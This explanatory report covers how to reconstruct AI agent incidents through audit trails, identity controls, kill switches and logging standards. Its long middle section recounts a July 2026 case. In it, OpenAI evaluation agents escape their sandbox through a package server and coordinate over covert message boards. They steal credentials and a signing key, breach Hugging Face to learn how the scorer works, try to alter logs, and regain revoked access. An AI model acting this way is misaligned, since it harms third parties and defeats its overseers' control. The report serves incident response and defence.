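# Reconstructing an AI agent incident: how audit trails, identity controls, kill switches and incident response work together

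## What does it take to reconstruct an AI agent incident?

An AI agent is an AI model that runs in a loop with tools, so it can act on other systems as well as produce text. A chatbot may draft a database command for a person to run, but an agent runs the command itself, reads the result and goes on to the next step. It may take hundreds of steps before anyone looks. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) lists research reports, online purchases and software development among the jobs agents do.

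The model only produces text. The software around it, called the harness, passes the model its inputs, carries out its requests and records the run in a transcript. Each request, such as running a command, querying a service or changing an entry, is called a tool call. The transcript contains the inputs, the tool calls, their results and, if the developer retains it, the model's written reasoning before it acts. An agent instance is one running copy, distinct from other copies of the same model with the same configuration. Its principal is the person or organisation it acts for. Its credentials are the keys, passwords or tokens that other systems accept as proof of identity or permission.

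Ezell and colleagues define an incident as an event in which the use of an agent directly or indirectly causes harm. *AI Incident Management* (Raunak and Cihon, 2026), written by staff at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), proposes separating attacks on an AI system, such as the theft of a model or a malicious instruction hidden in its inputs, from harm that an AI system causes through misuse or malfunction. With agents, the victim and the operator may classify the same event differently. When OpenAI agents under evaluation broke into the model-hosting company Hugging Face in July 2026, Hugging Face had to respond to an intrusion, while the agents' operator had to respond to a malfunction.

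### How it differs from an intrusion or a software fault

The usual methods for investigating intrusions and software faults don't work well for incidents involving AI agents. Intrusion investigators look for signs of an outsider, such as a login from an unusual place, a stolen password or an unauthorized program. Engineers investigating a software fault try to reproduce it by giving the program the same input again.

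An agent involved in an incident is often authorised to access the systems it affects. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), co-written with five other national cyber agencies, describes a procurement agent with broad access to an organisation's finances, email and contracts. An attacker compromises a minor tool in the agent's workflow, inherits the agent's permissions, and then alters contracts and approves payments. Because the attacker acts under a trusted identity, the audit logs look legitimate and the attack is detected late. In another scenario, an insider asks a patching agent to install a security update and clean up the firewall logs. The agent's permissions allow the deletion, so it does both, destroying part of the evidence. The trade publication SC Media points out that standard detection rules react to volume, speed or known attack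 patterns. An agent that oversteps its task while staying within its permissions may not trigger any of them.

Agents can also act differently when given identical prompts. The Australian guidance gives three reasons: randomness in the model, differences in the model's context, and changes in the environment. A re-run therefore shows something the agent might have done, which is useful for testing a hypothesis but can't replace a record made at the time. Ezell and colleagues want developers to keep the exact model version and settings such as the random seed so that investigators can attempt a re-run, but the web page or database entry that the agent read may have changed since.

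Delegation, the passing of limited authority from a principal to an agent or from one agent to another, can also hide where an incident began. An agent may start sub-agents that operators do not always see. *Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) describes a case in which agent A hands a task to agent B, which uses a third-party add-on to call an outside service and gets sensitive data back. The log contains B's call, but it does not show that A started the task or that B picked the add-on during the run. An investigator who relies on the log will therefore trace the incident to B but not to A.

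An incident with a simpler AI system may involve only one input and one output. *Beyond Predictable Paths* (Pustozerova, Bagdasarian and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent incident as unfolding over a sequence of reasoning steps, tool calls, memory accesses and effects on other systems. The paper treats this as a difference of degree, which seems right, since security teams have long dealt with insiders who hold valid passwords and with distributed software that fails only intermittently.

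### The five questions

A reconstruction has to establish what happened, which agent instance did it, under whose authority it acted, what inputs and reasoning led to the action, and whether everything has stopped. Evidence can establish some of these without the others. In an invented example, a company discovers one morning that a table of customer orders has gone from its database. The database log shows that the account "svc-ops" deleted the table at 02:14:07. This is a service account, which belongs to software rather than a person, and three agents share it: one clears out test data, one moves records to a new system, and one answers queries from the finance staff.

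The log seems to show clearly enough what happened, because it is a receiving-system log, made by the system the agent acted on, and it names the table. Many logs contain less. Nian and colleagues distinguish actions that appear in a log from actions an investigator can reconstruct from it. For example, a log may record that an agent called a database but omit the query and the data returned. In another of their examples, an agent sends an email, and the log omits that a policy check blocked an earlier version, that the agent changed the content and tried again, and that a person approved the second attempt. Without those steps, an investigator can't tell whether the agent followed the policy or got around it.

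Which instance acted is already unclear. The account name narrows the field to three agents and every running copy of each.

Authority is harder to establish, because technical permission to do something is different from a decision to do it by someone entitled to make that decision. The account was able to delete tables, but the database log doesn't show whether anyone had asked for this deletion or whether a person had to approve it first. *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026), a proposal for tamper-evident agent logs, uses a disputed deletion of a production database as one of its motivating scenarios. Investigators there must determine which tool call ran, which automated safeguard checked it and whether a human approved it. If the records have no field for approvals, they can't settle the dispute. Nian and colleagues prove that when a rule depends on a field that none of the relevant records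 contains, compliance is undecidable, however many events the system has logged.

The investigator needs the transcript to see the agent's inputs and reasoning. It may show that the agent interpreted a ticket to remove "old" tables too broadly, or that a document the agent read contained a planted instruction. Sources disagree about how much of the model's reasoning text to expect. Pustozerova and colleagues want operators to save all of it. SC Media argues that most production systems do not expose it, so a response plan's requirement for it will go unmet. It recommends a "decision trace" of what the agent had available at each step, what it selected and what came back. Ezell and colleagues would keep the reasoning text but caution that it does not always match the process that produced the action. It is therefore best to treat the reasoning text as a lead and base the account on the inputs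 and tool calls.

Responders, unlike auditors, need to ask whether everything has stopped. Nian and colleagues' list of questions for auditors overlaps with this one (what happened, in what context, whether it complied with policy, who was responsible, whether the evidence is trustworthy) but leaves that question out, presumably because an auditor arrives after the event, while a responder may arrive during it.

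### The four controls

The evidence comes from four controls, which different teams often run.

The audit trail is the set of time-ordered records, across all the systems involved, that investigators can use to check actions later. It is the main source on what happened and, if it includes transcripts, on the inputs. On its own, it cannot distinguish between agents that share an account, and it shows who had authority only if approvals and delegations were logged. It is also weak evidence that an agent has stopped, because an agent may still be running somewhere unlogged after the entries cease. According to the Australian guidance, tools can operate outside the monitoring boundary. Nian and colleagues acknowledge a similar gap in their coverage measure, which does not by itself distinguish a phase that never occurred from one that went unrecorded.

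An identity boundary is the limit of what one authenticated identity may do, and so of what an investigator can attribute to it. If each agent instance has its own credential, an investigator can tell which instance made a call and what it had permission to do. With "svc-ops", the investigator can trace both only to the group. NIST's *Back to the Future*, a blog post on agent identity, warns that shared credentials create gaps in accountability, and that an agent running commands under a person's own account undermines non-repudiation, the assurance that a party cannot credibly deny an action. The Australian guidance recommends that developers build each agent as a distinct principal with its own cryptographic keys. Practice is still developing, and a NIST concept paper (2026) asked for public comment on how to identify, authorise and audit agents. Even a perfect identity record doesn't show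 why the agent used its permission as it did, or whether the person or organisation it acted for wanted the result.

A kill switch is any control outside the agent that can terminate its program, revoke its credential before it expires, or suspend every agent of its type. The record of the switch shows who gave the order and when, and perhaps that the target shut down, but this does not establish that everything has stopped. If the operator terminates the agent that moves records, a sub-agent it started earlier may continue, a job it scheduled for the following night is still in the queue, and a password it copied still works. The agent's effects can also outlast it, since one changed database entry may, according to SC Media, set off automated workflows that carry the change into other systems. Nor does the record show what happened before someone used the switch. An operator who does not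 know which instance acted must either halt all three agents or guess which one to halt.

Incident response is the organised work of detecting an incident, containing it, investigating and repairing the damage. Containment, the step that stops an incident from spreading, usually has to begin before anyone fully knows the cause. Responders have no independent view of the agent's actions, so for the first four questions they depend on the other controls. What they add is judgement about conflicting evidence, and a record of what people knew and decided at each point, which no machine log contains. SC Media lists what they should collect:

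- the prompt and its context
- an inventory of the agent's tools and capabilities
- the log of actions
- the record of authority and delegation
- the outputs and their downstream effects
- a snapshot of the configuration

It also describes a common failure in which a team restricts the wrong identity because it acted before confirming the chain of delegation. Raunak and Cihon pose as an open question whether existing incident response guidance is adequate for such cases. NIST plans separate work on attacks against AI and on misuse or malfunction.

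### What interoperation means in practice

The controls work together when an investigator can match a fact in one record to its counterpart in the next. The transcripts show that either of two agents could have deleted the missing table. The agent that clears test data ran a clean-up script at 02:13:26, and the agent that moves records ran the same script at 02:14:06. Neither transcript lists the tables that the script deleted. The database entry of 02:14:07 fits the second call if the database and the harness keep the same time, but it fits the first if the database clock runs 40 seconds fast.

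If the harness had attached a unique identifier to each tool call, and the database had stored it with the deletion, the two records could be matched exactly without relying on timestamps. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) recommends something similar for requests between agents, with every log entry carrying an identifier for the overall workflow, another for the task that made the request, and the verified identity of the calling agent. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) points out that such links also reveal which records are missing.

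Investigators still need comparable clocks where such identifiers are missing, and Pustozerova and colleagues list inconsistent clocks among the technical difficulties of reporting on systems that run in parallel. Investigators need an agreed order of actions more than exact times. If an approval and a deletion are both logged at 02:14, a person may have authorised the deletion or signed off on it afterwards. *A Black Box for Agentic Processes* (2026) raises the same question, whether human approval preceded execution, in an illustrative workflow of several agents. A system can remove this doubt by requiring the tool call to include the approval's identifier, because the call then cannot come before the approval.

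Finally, people must be entitled to read one another's records. The database may belong to a supplier, the transcripts may contain customers' personal data, and a team with different managers may run the identity system. Access is harder still when an incident involves more than one company. *Agent Flight Recorder* includes a scenario in which one organisation's agent delegates a task to another's, harm follows, and the two sides disagree about whether anyone had authorised the action. In the EchoLeak vulnerability of 2025, an email with hidden instructions could make Microsoft 365 Copilot, an office assistant, disclose confidential data. Public advisories described the flaw, but without the activity logs, reasoning text and system documentation, Ezell and colleagues could not tell whether the model had failed to recognise the instructions as malicious or had recognised them and complied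 anyway.

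## What went wrong in the OpenAI–Hugging Face incident of July 2026?

OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test escaped from their isolated environment and broke into Hugging Face. They copied private code and data from Hugging Face's production systems without being instructed to. The intrusion lasted from 11 to 13 July 2026. OpenAI did not find out that its agents were behind it until 20 July, although some of its staff had seen agents reach the internet without permission in late May.

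The main source for the operator's side is OpenAI's technical report, published on 26 August after the security company CrowdStrike helped check its key findings. OpenAI wrote it under some legal pressure. WIRED reported that attorneys general from 15 states had asked the company to preserve evidence, and that Alabama's had issued a subpoena the week the report came out. All times below are in UTC.

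### One credential for many agents

The test, ExploitGym, measures whether a model can find and exploit weaknesses in software. OpenAI ran it without the safety filters it applies to its commercial products, to measure the models' full ability. Most of the activity came from an internal research model that OpenAI had trained to be persistent and to collaborate with other agents. Agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI also sells, played a smaller part.

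Each agent worked in a sandbox, an isolated virtual computer that was supposed to have no open internet access. Because agents often need to install software, OpenAI let them fetch it from Artifactory, JFrog's package server, which OpenAI ran on its own network. The server could reach the internet to download packages, so it was a possible way out of the sandbox.

Many workloads logged in to Artifactory with the same credential, which created the "svc-ops" problem on a much larger scale. To find out which agent had written a file, an investigator would have needed another clue, such as the sandbox's network address, or would have had to search the transcripts. The shared credential increased the risk of "insufficient attribution or visibility into a model's network actions," which OpenAI lists among the risks that its controls were meant to address.

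### What an internal team saw in May

On 8 May, an agent in a training run received a task that required files it could not reach. It tried to get online by attacking Artifactory and failed, but it did write a file to the server. Four days later, another agent that was missing a file left a note there asking whether anyone had it. From 13 May, other agents found such notes and added their own requests and replies, creating what OpenAI calls a message board.

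The agents could build the board without exploiting a vulnerability because the shared credential allowed them to write files. The identity system therefore had no violation to flag. Someone could discover that separate agents were communicating only by reading the files or the agents' transcripts.

By 26 May, agents were using Artifactory to reach the internet, with help from information on the board. Around the same time, an internal team saw an agent using the board and found cases of forbidden internet access. OpenAI does not identify the team or explain what the team did next. Metz and Stone reported for Bloomberg, in *OpenAI says it could have reacted sooner to prevent AI hack*, that the company knew about the internet access as early as late May. The team knew, but the people who would have to make the decisions in July did not have the information.

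Also on 26 May, agents found leaked login tokens belonging to Hugging Face users and used them to create a repository on the site. Hugging Face would probably have seen only requests from valid accounts. OpenAI has no evidence connecting this to the July intrusion, but agents had already used other people's credentials on Hugging Face six weeks before it.

The delay may have affected what the models learned, as well as leaving a gap in the network open. Willison (2026) dates the start of training for the "highly persistent" model to 11 June in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, which draws on OpenAI's talk at the Black Hat security conference. He notes that the model could benefit from messages that earlier models had left. OpenAI confirms that the agents which set up a new board in July had trained while the earlier one was available. When it later reviewed one training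 run that contributed to the model, it found that the more serious kinds of unauthorised communication rose sharply as training went on.

### 27 June: a correct finding and no stop

On the evening of 26 June, agents used a previously unknown flaw to gain administrator rights on Artifactory. They created two administrator accounts, at 20:28 and 20:37, which left direct evidence of a compromise in the server's list of users.

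The next day a security monitoring tool raised an alert about a port sweep, a systematic check of which services on a network will answer. Responders traced it to an ExploitGym evaluation and found that the agents were using Artifactory as an improvised message board and as a route to other parts of the network. Responders had a nearly full diagnosis two weeks before the attack on Hugging Face, but the on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the run.

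Two days later, on 29 June, the agents were running their own commands on the server. OpenAI does not report the reasons for the advice or whether the responders had looked at the user list, and first mentions finding an unauthorised user on 5 July. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Offers Straight-Laced Postmortem Of The HuggingFace Hack*, complained that the report contains essentially none of the reasoning of OpenAI's employees. That gap matters most here, because each possible reason would call for a different remedy. The on-call staff may have thought that network probing was normal in a hacking test, believed that the sandbox would hold, or felt that they had no authority to halt a research run.

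### 5 to 7 July: the server is repaired and the tests restart

Late on 4 July, the volume of agent activity made Artifactory unavailable. OpenAI's monitoring raised an alert on 5 July, and WIRED notes that the company has not explained the delay. Responders found an unauthorised user, unauthorised repositories and add-ons that could run commands. They took the server offline, preserved its storage and revoked the agents' credentials. They had a rebuilt server online by 01:16 on 6 July. OpenAI removed the shared credential from new workloads, blocked the vulnerable routes it knew about and reported the flaw to JFrog.

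This was a sound response to a compromised server, and it preserved evidence that a hurried rebuild could easily have destroyed. But it did not address the fact that agents in separate tests had learned to work together. OpenAI said the board's existence and the significance of the communication were "not apparent to leaders responsible for incident detection and response at that time". WIRED reported that Dane Stuckey, the company's chief information security officer, wrote on X that "we weren't aware of the agent covert comms at that point".

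By then the information was in several places. An internal team had seen the board in May, and responders had described it on 27 June. The agents' transcripts covered their side of the exchanges, and the preserved storage presumably contained the messages. None of this reached the leaders in a form they recognised as important.

The accounts differ on whether OpenAI deleted the messages deliberately. In Willison's timeline, OpenAI deleted them as part of its response to the outage, which would suggest that somebody knew what they were. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), a post that accompanied the technical report, describes the clearing of the board as a side effect of the rebuild. Willison was summarising a talk, so the company's written account is probably more reliable.

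Another sign came at 12:56 on 6 July, when three attempts to reach outside addresses through the rebuilt server failed. OpenAI includes the attempts in its list of events but does not say whether anyone saw them at the time. Cybersecurity evaluations resumed on 7 July.

At 00:06 on 8 July, agents reached the public internet again. That afternoon they started a new message board, this time by writing messages into folder names. OpenAI says these requests required no login, so removing the shared credential could not prevent them, and the account field in the server's log would now have been even less help in identifying the writer.

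### The attack on Hugging Face

The agents were trying to pass their test. ExploitGym has 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board were among those 198. In its technical report, OpenAI describes the agents as looking for solutions online. METR and Redwood Research, which examined the agents' transcripts, concluded instead that the agents could already produce answers and attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the automated scorer worked (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*). OpenAI largely agrees with them in its companion post.

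On 9 July, agents found a leaked login for a user's account at an outside storage service that OpenAI calls Organization 1, and began storing files and stolen credentials there. On 10 July, an agent found 14 working Hugging Face user credentials in a public dataset and shared them on the board. At 04:38 on 11 July, agents obtained the first secrets from Hugging Face's production systems, and at 16:07 they ran their first command there. In less than 13 hours, they went from controlling a single process to having administrator or equivalent access across several clusters (groups of linked servers). They eventually ran code on 41 production workers and downloaded four private code repositories. They also took credentials for the company's internal network, cloud services and messaging platform.

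OpenAI and Hugging Face each had different parts of the evidence. OpenAI's transcripts contained the agents' plans, often in plain words. One agent described the operation as "arguably unauthorized" and considered the risks before the attack went ahead. But OpenAI had no automated monitor reading the agents' reasoning in these evaluations. Hugging Face had logs from the systems that received the attack, which showed its effects but not who was running the agents.

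Hugging Face detected the intrusion and made it public on 16 July. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) attributed the attack to an autonomous agent system, based on a log of more than 17,000 events. By then, the company had revoked and replaced the credentials it knew were affected, but it did not know which model was involved. It considered a commercial model with its safeguards bypassed or an openly available model without restrictions, but did not mention the possibility of a laboratory's own safety test.

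OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day as a customer to ask whether the breach had affected its data. As far as OpenAI's account shows, nobody compared the attacker's traces with OpenAI's own systems at that time.

### How the two investigations met on 20 July

At 12:03 on 19 July, a security tool at OpenAI flagged unusual calls to identity services from accounts connected with Artifactory. OpenAI linked the alert to an ExploitGym run but did not yet see a connection with Hugging Face.

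Responders discovered the connection through routine clean-up. They found Hugging Face credentials in files they had preserved from the Organization 1 account, and on 20 July they contacted Hugging Face so that it could replace the credentials. Hugging Face replied that it had already replaced two of them during its own incident, and that its investigators had come across the hostname of OpenAI's Artifactory server and the same Organization 1 account.

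These were join keys, identifiers that appear in two records and show that both concern the same event, run or credential. The shared credentials were weak evidence on their own because two unrelated intruders can find the same leaked password, and OpenAI writes only that they made it "possible" that the companies were investigating one incident. The hostname pointed directly to a server that OpenAI ran. Both investigations independently found the same storage account, and the three identifiers together made coincidence unlikely. OpenAI announced its involvement on 21 July.

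### Why revoked access came back

While OpenAI was still investigating the alert of 19 July, agents were taking over part of its own research network. At 14:43, they read 956 secrets from a service that stores passwords and keys. These included credentials for the sensors of OpenAI's security monitoring tool, though the company does not report any interference with the tool. At 16:48, an agent created a new administrator account on Artifactory. Responders began stopping the evaluation runs at 17:37, more than five and a half hours after the alert, and deleted the new account at 00:55 the next morning.

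The agents had regained administrator access partly because of something earlier agents had left behind. A server such as Artifactory accepts a login token if it has a valid digital signature, made with the server's secret signing key. Revoking a token cancels only that token, so anyone who has the signing key can still issue new ones that the server will accept as its own.

Agents stole Artifactory's signing key on 13 July. Key material from that theft, along with what was needed to decrypt it, remained in a part of the server's cache that could be read without a login. On 19 July, agents running a different internal model in a separate test found it and made themselves a new administrator token. OpenAI's revocations of 5 July had removed the agents' earlier access but did not protect against tokens created later. Ending the runs that stole the key would not have helped either, because the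 later agents did not depend on them. OpenAI would have had to replace the key, and nothing in its account suggests that anyone there knew about the theft before the investigation that began on 19 July.

### A shutdown in stages

It took ten days from the first stop order to the last known shutdown.

| Date | What OpenAI stopped | What remained |
|---|---|---|
| 19 July | Began to stop active ExploitGym runs | New runs could still start |
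| 20 July | Blocked ExploitGym completely, removed 22 administrator accounts that agents had made, and disabled 311 repositories used for messages | Other work with the same family of models |
| 23 July | Reported all workloads of the model family shut down, and locked the model files | Some training or inference, apparently |
| 25 July | Stopped all training and inference for the main model and its derivatives | One checkpoint that staff had not yet identified |
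| 29 July | Shut down that checkpoint | None that OpenAI has reported |

Inference means running a trained model, and a checkpoint is a copy of a model saved during training. The entries for 23 and 25 July are hard to reconcile, because if every workload had stopped by 23 July, there should have been no training or inference left to stop on 25 July. OpenAI says only that the workloads "were reported shut down" by 23 July, so that report may have been incomplete, or "workloads" may have had a narrower meaning.

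OpenAI had decided to stop the whole family, but it could only stop the copies it knew about, and its inventory was missing the last checkpoint. The company describes this checkpoint as "low-traffic", which implies that something was still using it nine days after the match with Hugging Face. OpenAI does not report that the checkpoint caused any harm.

Responders also had to remove the agents' footholds, reinstall compromised machines and rebuild the affected cluster, its database and its storage. They shut off Artifactory for research workloads and later removed it from that environment.

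### Would OpenAI's present monitoring have caught it?

OpenAI says its current monitoring system would have paged the security team "more than a day before models breached Hugging Face systems". The system's automated monitors check an agent's reasoning text and actions for signs of misconduct. Before the incident, OpenAI used such monitors on many training runs and most of its internal coding agents, but not on these evaluations.

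There is some reason to believe the claim. The agents often stated openly what they were doing, and several wrote that it was unethical or beyond their task. Some also tried to alter their message logs to deceive the automated scorer. OpenAI says none of the attempts it observed changed the logs its monitors read.

However, OpenAI produced the estimate itself, after the event. It acknowledges that for its retrospective review it improved the monitor's ability to recognise the kinds of behaviour in this incident, "using the hindsight of our investigation", so the monitor could be expected to detect them. A fairer test would use incidents that the monitor's developers had not seen. OpenAI also gives no false-alarm rate, which matters a great deal in a hacking test because an agent doing its assigned task will also write about breaking into things.

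It is also unclear how much warning the alarm would have given. If "more than a day" earlier is counted from the first theft of Hugging Face secrets on 11 July, the page would have come by the early hours of 10 July. Agents had been back on the internet since the start of 8 July. OpenAI does not identify the activity that would have set off the alarm, so the page might have come before the agents regained internet access or well afterwards.

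Someone who received a page would also have had to decide to stop the tests. The alert of 27 June gave OpenAI two weeks' notice, and the internal team's observation in May gave more than six. Both came earlier than the warning OpenAI now says its monitors would have given, but neither led OpenAI to stop the tests. The estimate therefore depends at least as much on the company's new rules for pausing suspicious runs as on its software.

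Later events are another reason for caution. *OpenAI Ignored Employees Who Warned It Wasn't Doing Enough About Security*, a New York Times article that the Indian site DT Next republished in September, reports that new safeguards had not kept OpenAI's latest model off the internet, and that a retrospective review had found other unauthorised access that nobody had detected. The article does not specify whether the reasoning monitors were running in those cases, so it does not refute the claim about July. It does show that OpenAI's coverage still had gaps after the incident, or that its earlier records had contained more escapes than anyone had noticed.

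### What better connections could have changed

Several steps in the attack depended on vulnerabilities that neither OpenAI nor Hugging Face knew about, including the flaw that gave agents administrator rights in June, later flaws in Artifactory and weaknesses in how Hugging Face processed datasets. Sharing records more widely would not have revealed these vulnerabilities in advance. Even if OpenAI had stopped the June run, agents in a later test might have found the same ones.

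The first message board required no vulnerability, and OpenAI's staff saw it twice before the July outage. If the alert of 27 June had included the May observation, the on-call staff would have known that agents had used the server this way at least once before and had already reached the internet through it. They might still have let the run continue, but they would have had much less reason to treat the activity as an isolated oddity.

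The restart on 7 July looks like the most damaging failure of communication. The leaders responsible for the response knew the server had been repaired and the flaw patched, so resuming seemed reasonable. If they had also had the earlier reports, they would have had to ask whether agents that had cooperated once would look for another way to do so. Keeping the evaluations closed until someone had answered that question would have prevented this particular attack, even if nobody knew about the next vulnerability, because the agents that carried it out were taking those tests.

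OpenAI judged these missed signals slightly differently in two documents it published on the same day. In the technical report, it wrote that some of them "could have triggered an earlier response". In the companion post, it wrote that they "should have" and accepted that weak escalation contributed to the incident.

A better exchange on 17 July could have helped OpenAI more than Hugging Face, which had already responded to the intrusion. If Hugging Face had found the Artifactory hostname by then, and OpenAI had asked for technical traces of the attacker, the match might have happened up to three days earlier, before agents took over OpenAI's research cluster on 19 July. OpenAI's account does not establish when Hugging Face found the hostname. One step in the takeover used a Linux vulnerability that was already public.

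At least one missed warning was reportedly passed on to people with the authority to act on it, who chose to keep to the release schedule. According to the New York Times report, two employees wrote to top executives months before the attack to say that new models lacked adequate monitoring during tests. The executives replied that testing had to move as quickly as possible so that the models could be released on time. The Times is suing OpenAI over copyright, but it reports having seen the messages. A company spokesperson responded that OpenAI takes safety concerns seriously and has internal channels for reporting them.

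## What must the audit trail record, and when can it be trusted?

OpenAI could reconstruct much of the July incident because it still had its agents' transcripts. An operator that relied on default logging settings might have had very little to read. OpenTelemetry, an open-source project, defines common formats for the records software keeps of its own operation. Under its *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans*, logging software should leave out a model's instructions, inputs and outputs unless the user opts in, because the text is often large and sensitive. Operators therefore have to decide what to keep before an incident happens.

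### The record of one tool call

In the invented example of the missing orders table, two agents ran the same clean-up script within a minute of each other, and neither transcript listed the tables it deleted. A complete record of the later call, by the agent that moves records to a new system, might look like this:

| Field | Entry for this call | What it helps to establish |
|---|---|---|
| Time | Started 02:14:06, ended 02:14:08 UTC | When the action happened, and what came before it |
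| Trace and span identifiers | Run 7c1e, step 41, started by step 40 | Which run and which step the call belonged to |
| Agent instance | Record-moving agent, copy 3 | Which running copy acted |
| Model and configuration version | Model build of 2 June, standing instructions version 12 | What produced the decision, and what a re-run would need |
| Complete input | Ticket reading "remove old tables", plus the earlier steps of the run | What the agent had in front of it |
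| Retrieved documents and memory | Clean-up guide, revision 8, and a note saved in an earlier run | What else may have influenced it |
| Tool and arguments | Clean-up script, set to delete tables unused for 90 days | What exactly the agent requested |
| Authorisation decision | Allowed by rule 31, no human approval required | Under whose authority it acted |
| Result | Deleted one table, "customer_orders" | What the call did |

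With this record, the investigator would no longer have to infer from timestamps which agent deleted the table. But several of the fields are easy to fill in badly.

OpenTelemetry's *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans* has separate fields for the model that the software requested and the model that answered, since a request for "gpt-4" may go to a dated version such as "gpt-4-0613". The provider's name is the logging software's best guess and can be wrong when requests pass through an intermediary. The configuration version also has to cover the standing instructions, the list of tools and the harness's code, because a change to any of them can change what the agent does. Even with all of this and the same random seed, OpenTelemetry describes an identical result only as more likely.

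The audit trail must record the input as the model received it, which may differ from what the user sent. A harness assembles each input from the standing instructions, the request, earlier steps and tool results, and it may shorten a long history to make it fit. Suppose someone had told the agent to delete only test tables, and the harness had since dropped that message. An investigator who saw only the messages people sent could conclude that the agent ignored the instruction, but a record of the model's input would show that the instruction was missing.

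Retrieved documents raise a similar problem because OpenTelemetry's conventions make recording them optional and require only an identifier and a relevance score for each one recorded. A compliant log can therefore contain the clean-up guide's identifier but not its text. If someone edits the guide the next morning, the investigator will read a different version from the one the agent read. The log also needs to preserve the text of any notes the agent saves for later use and record which run wrote them, since the harmful instruction may have entered the agent's memory weeks before the incident.

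The authorisation decision is the field standard software is most likely to lack. In the version of the conventions that OpenTelemetry published before a June 2026 reorganisation, the record of a tool call has fields for the tool's name and type and the call's identifier, arguments, result and any error, but none for who or what allowed the call. An operator has to add that field, and should fill it in for refused calls as well as permitted ones.

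The result field contains only what the tool returned to the harness. From a result of "success", the investigator would have learned almost nothing about the orders table. A result also shows at most that one call has ended, and work the call started elsewhere may still be running.

### Traces, spans and an unfinished standard

A trace is the record of one whole job as it passes through different programs. A span is the record of one timed operation within the job, such as a single tool call. Every span carries the trace's identifier and its own, and every span except the first also carries the identifier of its parent, the span that started it. Software can use these identifiers to rebuild the job as a tree. In the example, the top span would cover the agent's whole run, with a span below it for each request to the model and each tool call. The deletion could appear under the tool call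 if the harness sent the tool call's identifiers with the request and the database recorded them.

Investigators need the whole tree of spans because OpenTelemetry spreads the evidence across it. For instance, the agent's identifier belongs to the agent's span, not the tool call's, so an investigator who finds a tool call without its parent span may know what happened but not which agent did it. Even the identifier may not show which running copy of the agent acted. Its example value resembles the name of a configured assistant, which many copies could share, so the operator would need a separate identifier for each copy.

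Developers designed tracing mainly to find slow or failing operations, which usually requires only a sample of traces. If a system keeps one trace in a hundred at random, it has a 99% chance of discarding the trace of any particular run. OpenTelemetry's optional mechanism for copying prompts and outputs to separate storage is a partial remedy, since it should work even when the system discards the span. Tracing software also normally sends a span when the operation ends, so a program that crashes during a tool call may leave no span for that call.

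A trace also covers only the parts of a system that have tracing code. Wang (2026), in *OpenTelemetry GenAI Conventions*, gives the example of a gateway, a server through which a company routes requests to AI models. The gateway can record which model answered and how long it took, but not planning, the use of local tools or any calls that bypass it. Wang writes for TrueFoundry, which sells such a gateway, so acknowledging these limits goes against the company's commercial interest.

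OpenTelemetry has not finished its conventions for generative AI. Every release from version 1.37 to 1.41 changed them, and in May 2026 they still had the status "Development", according to the database company Greptime (2026). In June the project moved them to their own repository, as a notice on the old page confirms (OpenTelemetry, *Moved*). Wang reports that the new repository was also marked "Development" and had no official release by 21 August. The conventions there cover ordinary model requests, planning, memory operations and calls made through the Model Context Protocol, a common way of connecting agents to tools.

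A change in field names can mislead an investigator who does not know about it. Version 1.37 of OpenTelemetry's conventions replaced the field "gen_ai.system" with "gen_ai.provider.name". Under OpenTelemetry's transition plan, logging software built for version 1.36 or earlier should keep using the old names by default so that existing searches keep working. Two agents at the same company can therefore record the same fact under different names. A search for one name will miss the other agent's records, and the empty result will look like evidence that nothing happened. Wang advises companies to lock the version they use and test it, which would help here if they also noted the version in each log.

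According to *Inside the LLM Call*, OpenTelemetry's conventions can record the full content of prompts, answers, tool calls and tool results, but only if the operator opts in. Otherwise, the log of the clean-up script might show only that an agent ran it at 02:14:06 for two seconds and that it did not return an error.

### From records to causes

Even with a complete log, an investigator needs hypotheses about what caused the incident and needs to know which records would tell them apart. Ezell and colleagues proposed a framework for this in August 2025. They adapted it from "human factors" methods, which safety investigators in fields such as aviation use after an accident to trace a person's mistake back to the conditions that made it likely.

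The framework divides causes into three groups:

- System factors come from how developers built the agent. They include its training data and feedback, the learning methods, the standing instructions and the scaffolding, which is the code around the model and largely corresponds to the harness.
- Contextual factors come from the particular use, such as an ambiguous task, a broken or over-powerful tool, or information that is missing, false or malicious.
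- Cognitive errors are flaws in what the agent did with its inputs. It may have overlooked something, misunderstood it, chosen badly or carried out a sound plan incorrectly.

System and contextual factors lead to a cognitive error, which leads to the incident. Ezell and colleagues use "cognitive" to describe observable behaviour and do not assume that agents think as people do.

The framework gives several possible explanations for the missing table, and they could all be true. The harness may have dropped the message about test tables (a system factor). The ticket's word "old" was vague, and the shared account gave the agent more power than it needed (both contextual factors). The agent may also have noticed that the finance staff still used the table and deleted it anyway, which would be a decision error. Each explanation requires a different fix, and fixing only the ticket would leave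 the next agent with the same account and harness.

To test such explanations, the framework calls for three kinds of evidence. Activity logs, the broadest source, contain the inputs and outputs of the model and every other component, including filters and any second model that checks the first. The agent's reasoning text, responses and actions can be relevant to all three groups of causes, but the user's prompt is relevant only to context.

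Investigators need system documentation and access to the system to learn what a single run cannot show them. They can check a change log to see whether the harness was updated the day before the incident. With access to the same model version, they can re-run the incident, and in a severe case the developer might have to let them examine the model itself. Even the developer cannot always determine the cause from documentation. After an April 2025 update made OpenAI's GPT-4o excessively flattering, the company could only suggest that several changes, each beneficial-looking alone, might have caused the problem in combination.

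Tool information covers what each tool can do, its version, the permissions it requires and its state before, during and after the agent used it. Ezell and colleagues also want to know how the agent got access to each tool, whether through the user's credentials, the developer's or an account it created itself. Activity logs may omit some of this information. For example, a browser agent's logs may consist of screenshots, which would not show that the user had accepted a data-collection policy in an earlier session.

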